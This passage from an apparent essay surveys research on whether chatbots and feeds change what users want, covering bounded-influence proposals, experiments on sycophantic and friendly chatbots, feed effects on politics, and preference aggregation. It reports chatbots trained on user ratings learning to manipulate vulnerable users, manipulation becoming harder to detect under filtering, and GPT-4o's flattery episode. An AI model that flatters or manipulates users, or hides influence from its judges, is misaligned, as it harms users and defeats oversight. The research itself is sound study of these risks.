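These results are about ratings more than preferences. A chatbot can get a good rating by telling an addict what he already wants to hear, without changing what he wants. The users were simulated by language models, which may reward manipulation more or less readily than people do. The 2024 study used small models. A more capable model might be better at spotting vulnerable users, but might also respond better to safety training.

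In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode supports the concern about training on users' approval, though it does not show that the model changed anyone's preferences.

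### Limiting how far a system may shift people

If an objective that forbids all influence permits almost nothing, a developer could allow limited influence instead. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose this in *Constructive Alignment* and call it bounded influence. They think systems cannot avoid influencing people, and they expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in most real situations. In their approach, the system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person.

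To measure influence, they compare the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here E_π[θₜ] is the person's expected preference state at time *t* under the system, E_π₀[θₜ] is her expected preference state under the baseline, and d is a measure of the distance between them. The system must keep the sum of these distances over the whole period within a budget B, and the distance at any one time within a maximum δ.

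Suppose Ana wants to spend half of her reading time on long articles, and would still want this after four weeks without a news app. With the app, the share she wants is 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in successive weeks. The gaps between these shares and 0.5 are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. If B is 0.5 and δ is 0.25, the app breaks both limits, because the total exceeds B and the fourth week's gap exceeds δ.

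Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but Δ measures the distance from the baseline, not the change since the week before. The app could push Ana from 0.5 to 0.3 overnight and stay within δ, while a slow slide to 0.2 over ten years would exceed it. To limit speed, they would need to cap how much Δ can grow from one week to the next.

The budget also counts a lasting change again every week. A permanent gap of 0.1 uses up the budget of 0.5 in five weeks, the same amount that a gap of 0.25 uses if it disappears after two weeks. Over a long enough period, the budget forbids almost any lasting influence. The formula can also miss influence altogether, because it compares expected states. If the app were equally likely to push Ana up to 0.9 or down to 0.1, her expected state would still be 0.5 and the gap would be zero. A developer could fix this by comparing the whole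 range of likely outcomes instead of the average.

These faults can be repaired, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran say it depends on the context. Sometimes it could be minimal intervention, while for an educational system it could be what a human tutor would do. They accept that minimal intervention is the wrong baseline for someone whose preferences are already developing badly, for example because of addiction. They also leave the budget and the maximum open, as normative choices for someone to make explicitly.

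A company that profits from engagement should not make these choices alone. It could use rival apps as the baseline, and if all its rivals did the same, the companies could together change people a great deal while each measured almost no difference from its baseline. A regulator would have less of a conflict of interest, but it would be deciding how much adults may let themselves be changed, which again raises the objection of paternalism.

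If each user chooses her own limit, Ana may want to raise hers after a year with the app because the app has influenced her, but forbidding the change would bind her to her earlier choice. A compromise would let her lower the limit at once but raise it only after some time away from the app. British gambling sites similarly make customers wait at least a day before raising their deposit limits. A day is probably too short when the change in her preferences took a year. Time away does not restore her old preferences, but it stops the app from steering her while she decides.

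Even a good limit treats all influence of the same size alike. A tutor who gives a girl a love of maths might influence her as much as a casino that gives her a love of roulette. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints. The system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, should avoid setting their short-term wants against their deeper values, and should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. Looking back at the end, the person should also endorse what happened. On its own, this last constraint would have the same weakness as final reward, since a thoroughly changed Bob endorses everything. It is more useful when combined with a limit on influence, because the Bob who looks back cannot then be very different from the one who would have existed anyway.

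### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024), Nora Ammann asks which changes in people's values are legitimate. She thinks AI systems could go wrong by causing illegitimate changes, as Bob's system does, or by preventing legitimate ones, as the robot does when it keeps the player away from the onions. A developer who worried only about manipulation might therefore build a system that kept people's values from changing at all.

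For Ammann, legitimacy depends largely on how a change comes about, and especially on whether the person keeps some control over it. This helps distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though their scores are identical. Suppose Diana hired the trainer, knows that it will nudge her when she is tired, and can switch it off. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, the system does not tell him how they will affect him, and believing them makes him distrust anyone who might talk him out of them. If instead Diana's trainer lied to her about her health and Bob had asked to study conspiracy theories with a good historian, many people would reverse their verdicts.

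People will disagree about harder cases. A woman who joins a strict religious community may do so freely and then lose touch with everyone who could offer her another view. Her family may say she lost control at some point, while she may say she has never been freer. A regime can also affect how much control people expect to have, so judgements of a process's legitimacy can depend partly on the process itself. But they also depend partly on facts that Bob's later opinions cannot change, such as whether the system lied to him and whether he could have left.

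Developers could put some of these facts into training. An ordinary decision process can include the whole history of a conversation, so a reward function can subtract points for a lie told at the third step even if the user is delighted by the tenth. But whoever subtracts the points has to recognise the lie. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, filtering out bad answers sometimes led to manipulation that was harder to see, so a system trained to avoid illegitimate influence may partly learn to avoid the kinds its judges can detect.

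## Evidence that AI systems change what users want

Experiments on simulated users can show what a chatbot learns to do, but not whether it changes what real people want. Researchers have tested this directly, mostly by having people talk to a chatbot or read a feed for a while and then asking what they would choose. In several of these experiments, using a system made people want more of it. A company could cite this demand as evidence that its product is good for users. That evidence is weak if the product created the demand, but people also go back to things because they have tried them and found them good.

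### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with American adults who recalled a recent emotional experience. Participants first said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant, and about two-thirds chose the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which it was, and had them exchange text messages with it for five minutes. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Chatbots and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, participants said whether they would discuss their next significant emotional experience with an AI companion or a human stranger.

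| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (529 people) | 68% | 70% |
| Human (415 people) | 62% | 46% |

After one short conversation with a chatbot or a human, most people in each group preferred the kind of partner they had just talked to. The partner affected people's preferences whether they had first asked for AI or a human. If an official used these answers to decide whether chatbots or human strangers serve people better, the result would depend on which kind of partner people had just tried, much as each group in the harvest village could prefer the regime it grew up with.

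Most of the gap comes from the people who talked to a human. The share choosing AI fell by about 17 points in that group and barely rose in the chatbot group. This comparison is rough, because the two questions were worded differently and every group had a conversation. The likely explanation is that many people had avoided strangers for fear of being judged, and that talking to one made them less afraid. On a seven-point scale, people rated their human partner 1.2 points more non-judgmental than they had expected. The results don't suggest that five minutes with a chatbot made people want chatbots much more.

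Beliefs about the chatbot also changed. People who talked to it rated its emotional support about one point higher than they had expected. Those who had first wanted a human ended up rating its support as highly as the people who had chosen AI did at the start. They wanted support before and after, but changed their belief about where to get it. Like Ana's discovery about the apple grower's spray, this need not involve any change in how they ranked things.

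Another result supports the preference-satisfaction standard. People rated the chatbot's empathy above a human's only if they had asked for a chatbot, although an automated check found its replies equally empathic whether they had asked for it or not. Their choices therefore partly predicted what they would enjoy. But their next choice depended on the partner they happened to get.

The experiments have some weaknesses. Anyone who waited three minutes without a human match got the chatbot instead, so the assignment was not perfectly random. People also answered right after the conversation, when it was fresh in their minds. The human was always a stranger, and people who prefer a chatbot to a stranger may still prefer a friend or relative to either.

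### A month with ChatGPT

To see whether the shift lasts, Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day experiment with OpenAI, which supplied the conversation records. They declare no competing interests. Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both a chatbot and a human, and this time the human could be a friend.

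| Topic of the daily conversations | Chose a chatbot, first day | Chose a chatbot, last day | Chose a human, first day | Chose a human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Across all 981 participants, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The experiment had no group that avoided AI, but the non-personal group used the same product for the same month and hardly changed. Getting used to ChatGPT therefore does not by itself explain the shift in the other groups.

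The fall in the share choosing a human is less certain. Only the group with personal topics had a significantly larger fall than the non-personal group. These two groups already differed on the first day, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose a chatbot. The statistical comparison adjusts for this, but such a large gap is unusual in a randomized experiment. Dropout may have contributed, since fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. The study also relied on participants' reports of whom they would choose, which may differ from whom they actually turn to after a bad day.

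Shi and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings, or expressed empathy or affection, were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after accounting for what they chose at the start. This does not prove that the validation caused the shift, because people who are warming to a chatbot will probably tell it more of their problems, which gives it more feelings to validate.

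They conclude that choices of emotional support are path-dependent, meaning that earlier experiences influence later choices, and the results support this. But earlier experiences can influence a person's choices by teaching her something or by changing what she wants, and the month-long experiment fits both explanations. Someone who only asks ChatGPT about non-personal matters neither learns how well it comforts people nor gets used to being comforted by it.

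### Learning by trial or an induced taste

Learning by trial means finding out from experience which option gives you more of what you already wanted. An induced taste is a change in what you want caused by using the product. Both can increase demand by the same amount.

Suppose Ana scores her conversations from 0 to 10, and the meaning of each score doesn't change over time. She gives a talk with her friend a 6 and expects to give a talk with a chatbot a 4. After trying the chatbot for a month, she prefers talking with it to talking with her friend.

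| | Friend, before | Friend, after | Chatbot, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana learns that the chatbot is better than she thought | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Ana gets used to instant replies and loses patience with her friend | 6 | 3 | 4 |

In both cases she chooses the chatbot and would pay to keep it, and the company's records of her use could be identical. But she has gone from 6 to 7 in the first case and from 6 to 4 in the second. An induced taste can also leave her better off, as Hayek thought a taste for novels did. For example, she might come to enjoy the chatbot so much that a talk with it was worth 9. Her later demand for the chatbot does not show which of these has happened.

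If a user has only learned from a product, her later choice is better evidence of her interests than her earlier one because she knows more. A defender of the preference-satisfaction standard can then rely on the later choice. If the product has changed her taste, her earlier and later rankings conflict, and Satz's objection applies.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by having participants try both options in a random order. Half would talk to a chatbot for a month and then to a human for a month, and the other half would do the reverse. After a break, so that neither experience was fresher, the researchers would ask everyone to choose between them. Both halves would then have much the same information, so if they chose alike, learning could explain the earlier difference. If their choices still depended on the order, something other than information would have changed, as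 it had for Rosa and the cousin who tried the two regimes in the opposite order.

Researchers could also show people who haven't used the chatbot how similar users rated a month with it. If these people's choices changed as much as the users' did, that would be evidence that the users' choices changed because they learned what the chatbot was like. It would also help to check which users came to want the chatbot more. People who learn about a product by using it should want it more if it was better than they expected and less if it was worse. If they want it more despite enjoying it less than they expected, learning how enjoyable it is can't be the reason.

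### Liking it less and wanting it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to this last check. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very friendly, and randomly assigned one to each person. To make the versions, they added or subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it behave as if it wanted a relationship.

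The friendly versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the advantage was only 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. After the month, people with a friendly version were still about 6 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future. They also reported more sadness about the conversations ending. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, a friendly version made no significant difference to their interest in companionship a month later, so the quick shift that Shi and colleagues found may not last without repeated use.

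Kirk and colleagues see signs of a split between wanting something and liking it, which psychologists also find in addiction. Of the participants they followed over time, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can induce a taste, but learning could explain part of it. Even at the end, people found the friendly versions more engaging than the cold ones. People who had learned that AI company was pleasant could sensibly want more of it, even if the novelty had worn off. Those with a cold version might also have learned that AI made a poor companion, which would widen the gap. The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, and people often miss things most when they are about to lose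 them.

The experiment also measured effects other than the change in demand. A friendly version improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than a cold one did, but this benefit shrank over the month. Friendly versions also made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. A month with a friendly version made no discernible difference on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. People who discussed their emotions every day ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics.

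Demand therefore rose without any measured improvement in well-being. A defender of the standard could fairly reply that people want a pleasant chat for its own sake and don't expect it to cure their loneliness. But that reply doesn't support a company's claim that repeat use shows its companion makes people less lonely. If developers train chatbots on ratings from first conversations, the friendly versions will also look almost three times as far ahead on engagement as they were a month later.

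### Flattery and other people

A sycophantic AI flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies of its effects in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The UK AI Security Institute helped fund the work. One researcher was working at Microsoft and another had recently been under contract to Google DeepMind, though they declare no competing financial interests.

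The longest study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most of them had twelve conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group had none. The researchers chose situations in which flattery could do harm, such as a plan to end a friendship. Each week, chatbot users rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the chatbot and how inclined they were to take one to close friends or family. People still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. This small effect appeared early and then stayed about the same, which fits better with people quickly discovering that they enjoy flattery than with their slowly developing a taste for it.

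A second result looks less like users learning about the chatbot. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version. They spent as much time with other people as before, and the researchers found no significant difference in how well they felt those people understood them. But they now felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by their friends, and those with the smallest gap tended to be the least satisfied. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

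If so, Ana's friend is as good a listener as ever, but Ana gets less out of talking to her. In Hirsch's childcare circle, by contrast, the alternative got worse because other families left. But the difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, so the result needs repeating. In another of the studies, 592 people had a single conversation about a problem, and those who talked to the sycophantic version expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take slightly more effort. That expectation could be correct, since friends do sometimes need things explained twice.

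In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, in random order and without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

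Everyone tried all three versions, and the order made no detectable difference, so the result is not explained by which version people tried first. Most people seem to like sycophancy immediately, which makes the result a harder case for the standard than an induced taste would be. A developer who gave people what they chose after a fair comparison would give most of them the version that left a different group slightly less satisfied with their friends. A defender of the standard can reply that people did not know about that effect when they chose, and that the standard should use informed preferences. But the effect took weeks to measure, so a three-message trial could not have shown it to them.

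### Values that shifted for one task

Some changes are too brief to count as new tastes. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner is happy. After writing each piece of advice, people filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed text the researchers had compiled from the same models' answers. The chatbots had instructions to help people think and not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

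After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal concerns relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale, a small to medium effect, and was similar for all three chatbots. Most of it came from higher ratings for values such as achievement and power, while ratings of concern for others hardly fell. By the next dilemma, which people tackled without AI, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared. The whole session typically took less than half an hour.

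Rahman and colleagues interpret the shift as a change in which values were on people's minds, and its quick reversal supports this. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time thinking about the dilemma may explain some of the effect.

A shift this short can still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city may decide before the effect wears off, and the move will last much longer than half an hour. The shift also creates a problem for developers who want to train a system on people's stated values, because answers given at the end of a conversation will partly reflect that conversation. When the effect fades this quickly, developers could largely avoid the problem by asking beforehand or waiting a while.

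### Feeds and recommendations

A recommender can change what people watch without changing their tastes, because people choose from what they see. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix that made some kinds of programme more prominent for five weeks, with eight groups of about a million users each. If viewers who see more series on the screen then watch more series, that may only reflect the change in their options. To look for a change of taste, Netflix would have to restore the usual recommendations and see whether these viewers still watched more series.

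Even that test could mislead. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform increased use of the platform even after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the algorithm learned from users' behavior during the campaign and then showed them more engaging content. Later demand can therefore rise because the system has learned about users, even if they have learned nothing and want the same things as before.

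The best evidence on attitudes comes from an experiment on the platform X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others had to switch from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one.

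Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people use X more and moved their political views to the right. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. The effect on a combined index of political attitudes was 0.12 standard deviations. The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

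A view about an investigation is largely a belief. A ranking of political issues is closer to a preference, but someone who reads more posts about crime may rank crime higher because she thinks there is more of it. The experiment therefore shows that a feed can change people's political attitudes, but not how much of that change is in what they ultimately want.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the accounts users followed while it was on. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards, so turning it off did not bring back the feed they would have had without it. Their attitudes may have stayed the same because they were still reading the same people, which would be a lasting change in their habits and options more than in their tastes.

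This also makes an earlier null result harder to interpret. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The algorithms may have had no influence, or they may have changed users' attitudes before the experiment began. The results from X make the second possibility more plausible, but X is a different platform. The effect there appeared among the 24% of users who had been using the chronological feed even though the algorithmic feed was the default, and these users may not be typical.

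Other experiments change the ranking itself. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarization, on 9,386 social media users. It reports that polarization can be reduced without sacrificing engagement. If two feeds keep people equally engaged but leave them with different attitudes, a platform can't use engagement to determine which feed is better for them. It can't rely on the users' own political views either, since those views depend partly on the feed.

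Most of these experiments lasted between half an hour and seven weeks, which may be too short to see the full effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of experiments in industry, cites one at the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and one year. In a YouTube experiment that made recommendations more varied, the effect on daily viewing was still growing after four months. The effects of chatbots might also grow as people build daily routines around them, or shrink as the novelty wears off, and we can't tell which from a four-week trial.

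## Aggregating preferences that the process itself changes

Most of the experiments on chatbots and feeds measured changes in individuals, but the developer of a chatbot usually needs one set of rules for millions of people. She therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns everyone's rankings into a single ranking or choice for the group. Majority voting is the best-known example. If the decision then changes what people want, the next vote will aggregate preferences that the last one helped to form.

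### Arrow's assumption

Arrow, who doubted that a market in blood would reduce the altruism in giving it, also founded the modern theory of aggregation rules with *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He assumed that individual values are "taken as data" and that the decision process cannot alter them (quoted on the website Quotewise). He called this the standard view in economics and classical liberalism, though he noted that Veblen, Clark and Knight had thought it unrealistic. He added that if the method of choosing can affect people's values, it becomes much harder to learn "what is meant by one method's being preferable to another". Arrow counted both the market and voting as methods of social choice, so his remark anticipates Satz's objection by almost sixty years.

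He had good reason to set the problem aside, because aggregation is difficult even when preferences are fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives an example with three people and three options. One person ranks them A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle. Arrow proved that other rules cannot avoid all such trouble. With three or more options, no rule can do all of the following:

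- produce a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings
- rank X above Y whenever everyone does
- decide between X and Y using only how people rank those two
- avoid giving one person the power to settle everything

With only two options, majority voting meets all these conditions. A choice between two policies therefore shows what changing preferences do on their own.

### A hundred voters

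Suppose the harvest village has 100 voters, who vote each year between hiring and sharing, with the majority deciding. Thirty-five always vote for hiring and 40 always vote for sharing. The other 25 are influenced by the regime they have just lived under.

| How the 25 vote | Votes after a year of hiring | Votes after a year of sharing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the regime they are used to | 60 hiring, 40 sharing | 35 hiring, 65 sharing | The village keeps whichever regime it starts with |
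| For the regime they do not have | 35 hiring, 65 sharing | 60 hiring, 40 sharing | The village switches every year |

If the 25 vote for what they are used to, whichever regime the village started with wins every annual vote. A landlord's decision to impose hiring a century ago could therefore still determine the result today, even though a majority of at least 60 looks like a clear mandate.

If the villagers vote for what they don't have, no result is stable, because each year a clear majority overturns the previous one. This differs from the circle in the Encyclopedia's example, where the three people never change their minds. Voting every ten years would make the village switch less often but would not give it a settled answer.

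The village could add up the votes people would cast under each regime. Sharing would win by 105 to 95 in both cases. But each of the 25 would vote once for each side, so their votes would cancel out and the 75 villagers with fixed views would decide for everyone. The village would also need to know how people would vote after living under a regime it may never have tried.

None of this matters if a majority has settled on the same option. If 51 villagers always voted for sharing, the other 49 could change their minds without affecting the result. Otherwise, close votes are the main concern, because a small change in preferences can reverse them.

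### Stable policies and best policies

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar feedback loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default. The paper also gives recommendations as an example, because they shape people's preferences and therefore what people consume. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on new data, but the retrained model changes people's behaviour again.

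Let D(*m*) be the data that people produce once a developer has deployed model *m*, and let L(*m*, D) be the model's average error on data D. Perdomo and colleagues separate two properties:

- A model *m* is stable if L(*m*, D(*m*)) ≤ L(*m′*, D(*m*)) for every other model *m′*. Given how people respond to *m*, no other model would do better.
- A model *m* is optimal if L(*m*, D(*m*)) ≤ L(*m′*, D(*m′*)) for every other model *m′*. No other model would do better once people had responded to that one instead.

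In the village, a regime is stable if the people who have lived under it vote to keep it. To find the best regime, we need a fixed standard, such as the number of villagers who have the regime they prefer. If the 25 like what they are used to, that number is 60 under hiring and 65 under sharing, so hiring is stable even though sharing is better. If the 25 want what they don't have, the number is 35 under hiring and 40 under sharing. Sharing is still better, but it isn't stable because 60 villagers will vote to end it. A weakness of this standard is that a regime scores higher if living under it makes people prefer it.

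A fixed standard can also be a bad one. The numbers in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin also work for a news app. Suppose readers would click on a story about city politics 70% of the time if the app's prediction had no effect on them. But the app gives the story more space when it predicts a click, and readers come to like such stories more. For each percentage point the prediction is above 50%, the share who click rises by a fifth of a point.

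| App's prediction | Share who click | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The error for one reader is the difference between the prediction and what she does, with a click counting as 1 and no click as 0. If the developer keeps retraining the app, its prediction rises from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and settles at the stable prediction of 75%, which matches the share of readers who click. The optimal prediction is 83%, although only 77% of readers then click. Its average squared error is lower because it makes readers more alike, and people who nearly all do the same thing are easier to predict. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to change readers' tastes, whether or not the readers benefited.

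Retraining may never settle. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, people do the opposite of what the model predicts, so its predictions alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely, much as the village switches between regimes. The optimal prediction is a half. The village could try a similar compromise by letting half the farms hire, although a mixed regime would have its own effect on the 25.

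Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function is smooth and sufficiently curved. They also show that stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general the two can be far apart. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), adds that there may be several stable models, and that it is much easier to check whether a model is stable than whether it is optimal. A developer can check stability using only the data people produce under the current model, but to check optimality she has to know how people would respond to every alternative. A government judging its own policies has the same difficulty.

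The basic theory leaves out memory, so it assumes people respond to each model as if it were the first they had encountered. That assumption fits voters who are influenced only by the past year, but not Rosa, whose tastes took ten years to change.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

Asking people what they want before introducing a policy may not avoid the feedback, because on many subjects people have no ranking ready and work one out when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others call such preferences constructed. In his experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, then named a higher price for the bet they had turned down. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the size of the prize, so neither answer is obviously the real preference.

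Contingent valuation is a survey method that economists use to value things nobody sells, such as a clean lake. They ask people what they would pay and add up the answers. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. A government that used these answers to calculate the value of one bird would get a figure about 90 times higher from the first group than from the last.

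The answers may still show how strongly people support protecting birds, even if people did not mean them as a price for saving a particular number of birds. But then the total measures support, and a government cannot compare it with the cost of covering the ponds.

Kanwal and Tran conclude from this kind of research that asking people for a preference is "itself an intervention in preference formation". They mention that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor describes the chance of survival rather than the equivalent chance of death. After making a choice, people also often come to value the option they chose more highly and the one they rejected less, especially if their initial preference was weak. A first vote on an unfamiliar subject might therefore make voters more attached to whichever side they happened to pick.

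Construction poses a different problem from the 25 villagers, who have a clear preference at any given time, though it changes with the regime. A person who constructs an answer has no earlier preference for the question to distort, so asking her sooner doesn't help. Asking in several ways does. If people rank the options the same way whether they choose, rate or price them, and different wordings make no difference, the ranking probably doesn't come from the question. For example, people who prefer having enough to eat to going hungry will say so however we ask.

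### Changing preferences on purpose

Some researchers respond by giving people time and information to construct a better answer. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them a booklet of competing arguments. The participants then meet, usually for a weekend, to discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. At the end they take the survey again.

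*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, by Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013), uses data from deliberative polls to examine whether discussion makes voting cycles less likely. Discussion could do this even if people don't agree on an answer, as long as they agree about what kind of dispute they are having.

Suppose the options in the Encyclopedia's example are to spend a little (A), a moderate amount (B) or a lot (C) on a library. Two of the three people have a favourite amount and like the others less the further they are from it. The third ranks the options C, A, B because she thinks a moderate budget would buy a library too small to be useful, so the town should either build a good one or spend very little. If discussion persuades her that a moderate library would be useful, she may change her ranking to C, B, A.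 The three people still have different favourites, but B now beats both A and C by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences no longer run in a circle.

List and colleagues measured the share of participants whose rankings fitted a common scale like this one. The share rose after deliberation, especially on subjects that people had not already thought much about and among participants who seemed to have deliberated well. Participants did not generally become more likely to agree on the best option. Deliberation therefore seems to make majority voting work better in Arrow's terms, by changing the preferences that he took as given.

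Whether agreement on a common scale also gives the result more authority depends on why people changed their minds. If the woman with the unusual ranking learned that small libraries are popular in other towns, her new ranking is better informed, and she would probably want the town to use it. If she gave up her old ranking because the booklet presented the whole subject as a question of how much to spend, the rankings fit together better but a reasonable view has been lost. Organisers can create a common scale just by how they describe the options, so more agreement on it doesn't by itself show that the discussion went well.

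A better check would be to run the poll several times with separate samples, different moderators, and booklets by people with different sympathies. If the groups start with different views and end with similar ones, their conclusion probably doesn't depend on who ran the discussion. If they move in different directions, each result is better evidence of what happened that weekend than of what the public would think after reflection.

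Even in a good deliberative poll, the participants may come to want something that most people in their town do not, and the rest of the town will have to live with the result. People accept the verdict of a jury whose evidence they haven't heard, but they have usually had some say in setting up the courts. An organiser who wants the same trust should at least publish the arguments that changed participants' minds, so that others can see whether those arguments change theirs.

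### Public input into the rules of an AI system

Developers already aggregate preferences when they pool many people's ratings to train a chatbot. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) cites research showing that this pooling is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each person in effect gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank a brief answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one third, while the other 40 rank them detailed, rambling, brief. The detailed answer wins with 140 points to 120 for the brief one, although 60 raters prefer the brief one. Without the rambling answer, the brief one would have won by 60 to 40. The model usually writes the answers that people compare, so it can affect the result without changing anyone's preferences.

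A more open method is to ask the public for written rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

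To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then multiplied the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. If everyone in one group accepts a statement but only a fifth of the other does, it scores 0.2, even if the first group is large enough that most participants agree. This protects the smaller group from being outvoted. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement that 85% of each group accepted would just have missed it. The researchers chose this number so that the public's rules would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, and did not derive it from what participants wanted.

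They then trained one model to follow the public's rules and another to follow Anthropic's. The models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the public's model showed less social bias. It was more likely to reframe contentious topics positively than to refuse. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that these results point toward a more democratic kind of alignment, and that people can understand and debate written rules much more easily than the choices of paid raters. Written rules do have that advantage, but the tests don't show whether people who use the model still want those rules, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how well the model followed them.

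The researchers may have influenced the rules by starting the voting with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's rules. They did this because participants in a trial run without examples had been confused. They think the statements made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. They also excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, which improved the quality of the answers but removed some of the people whose views AI had influenced least.

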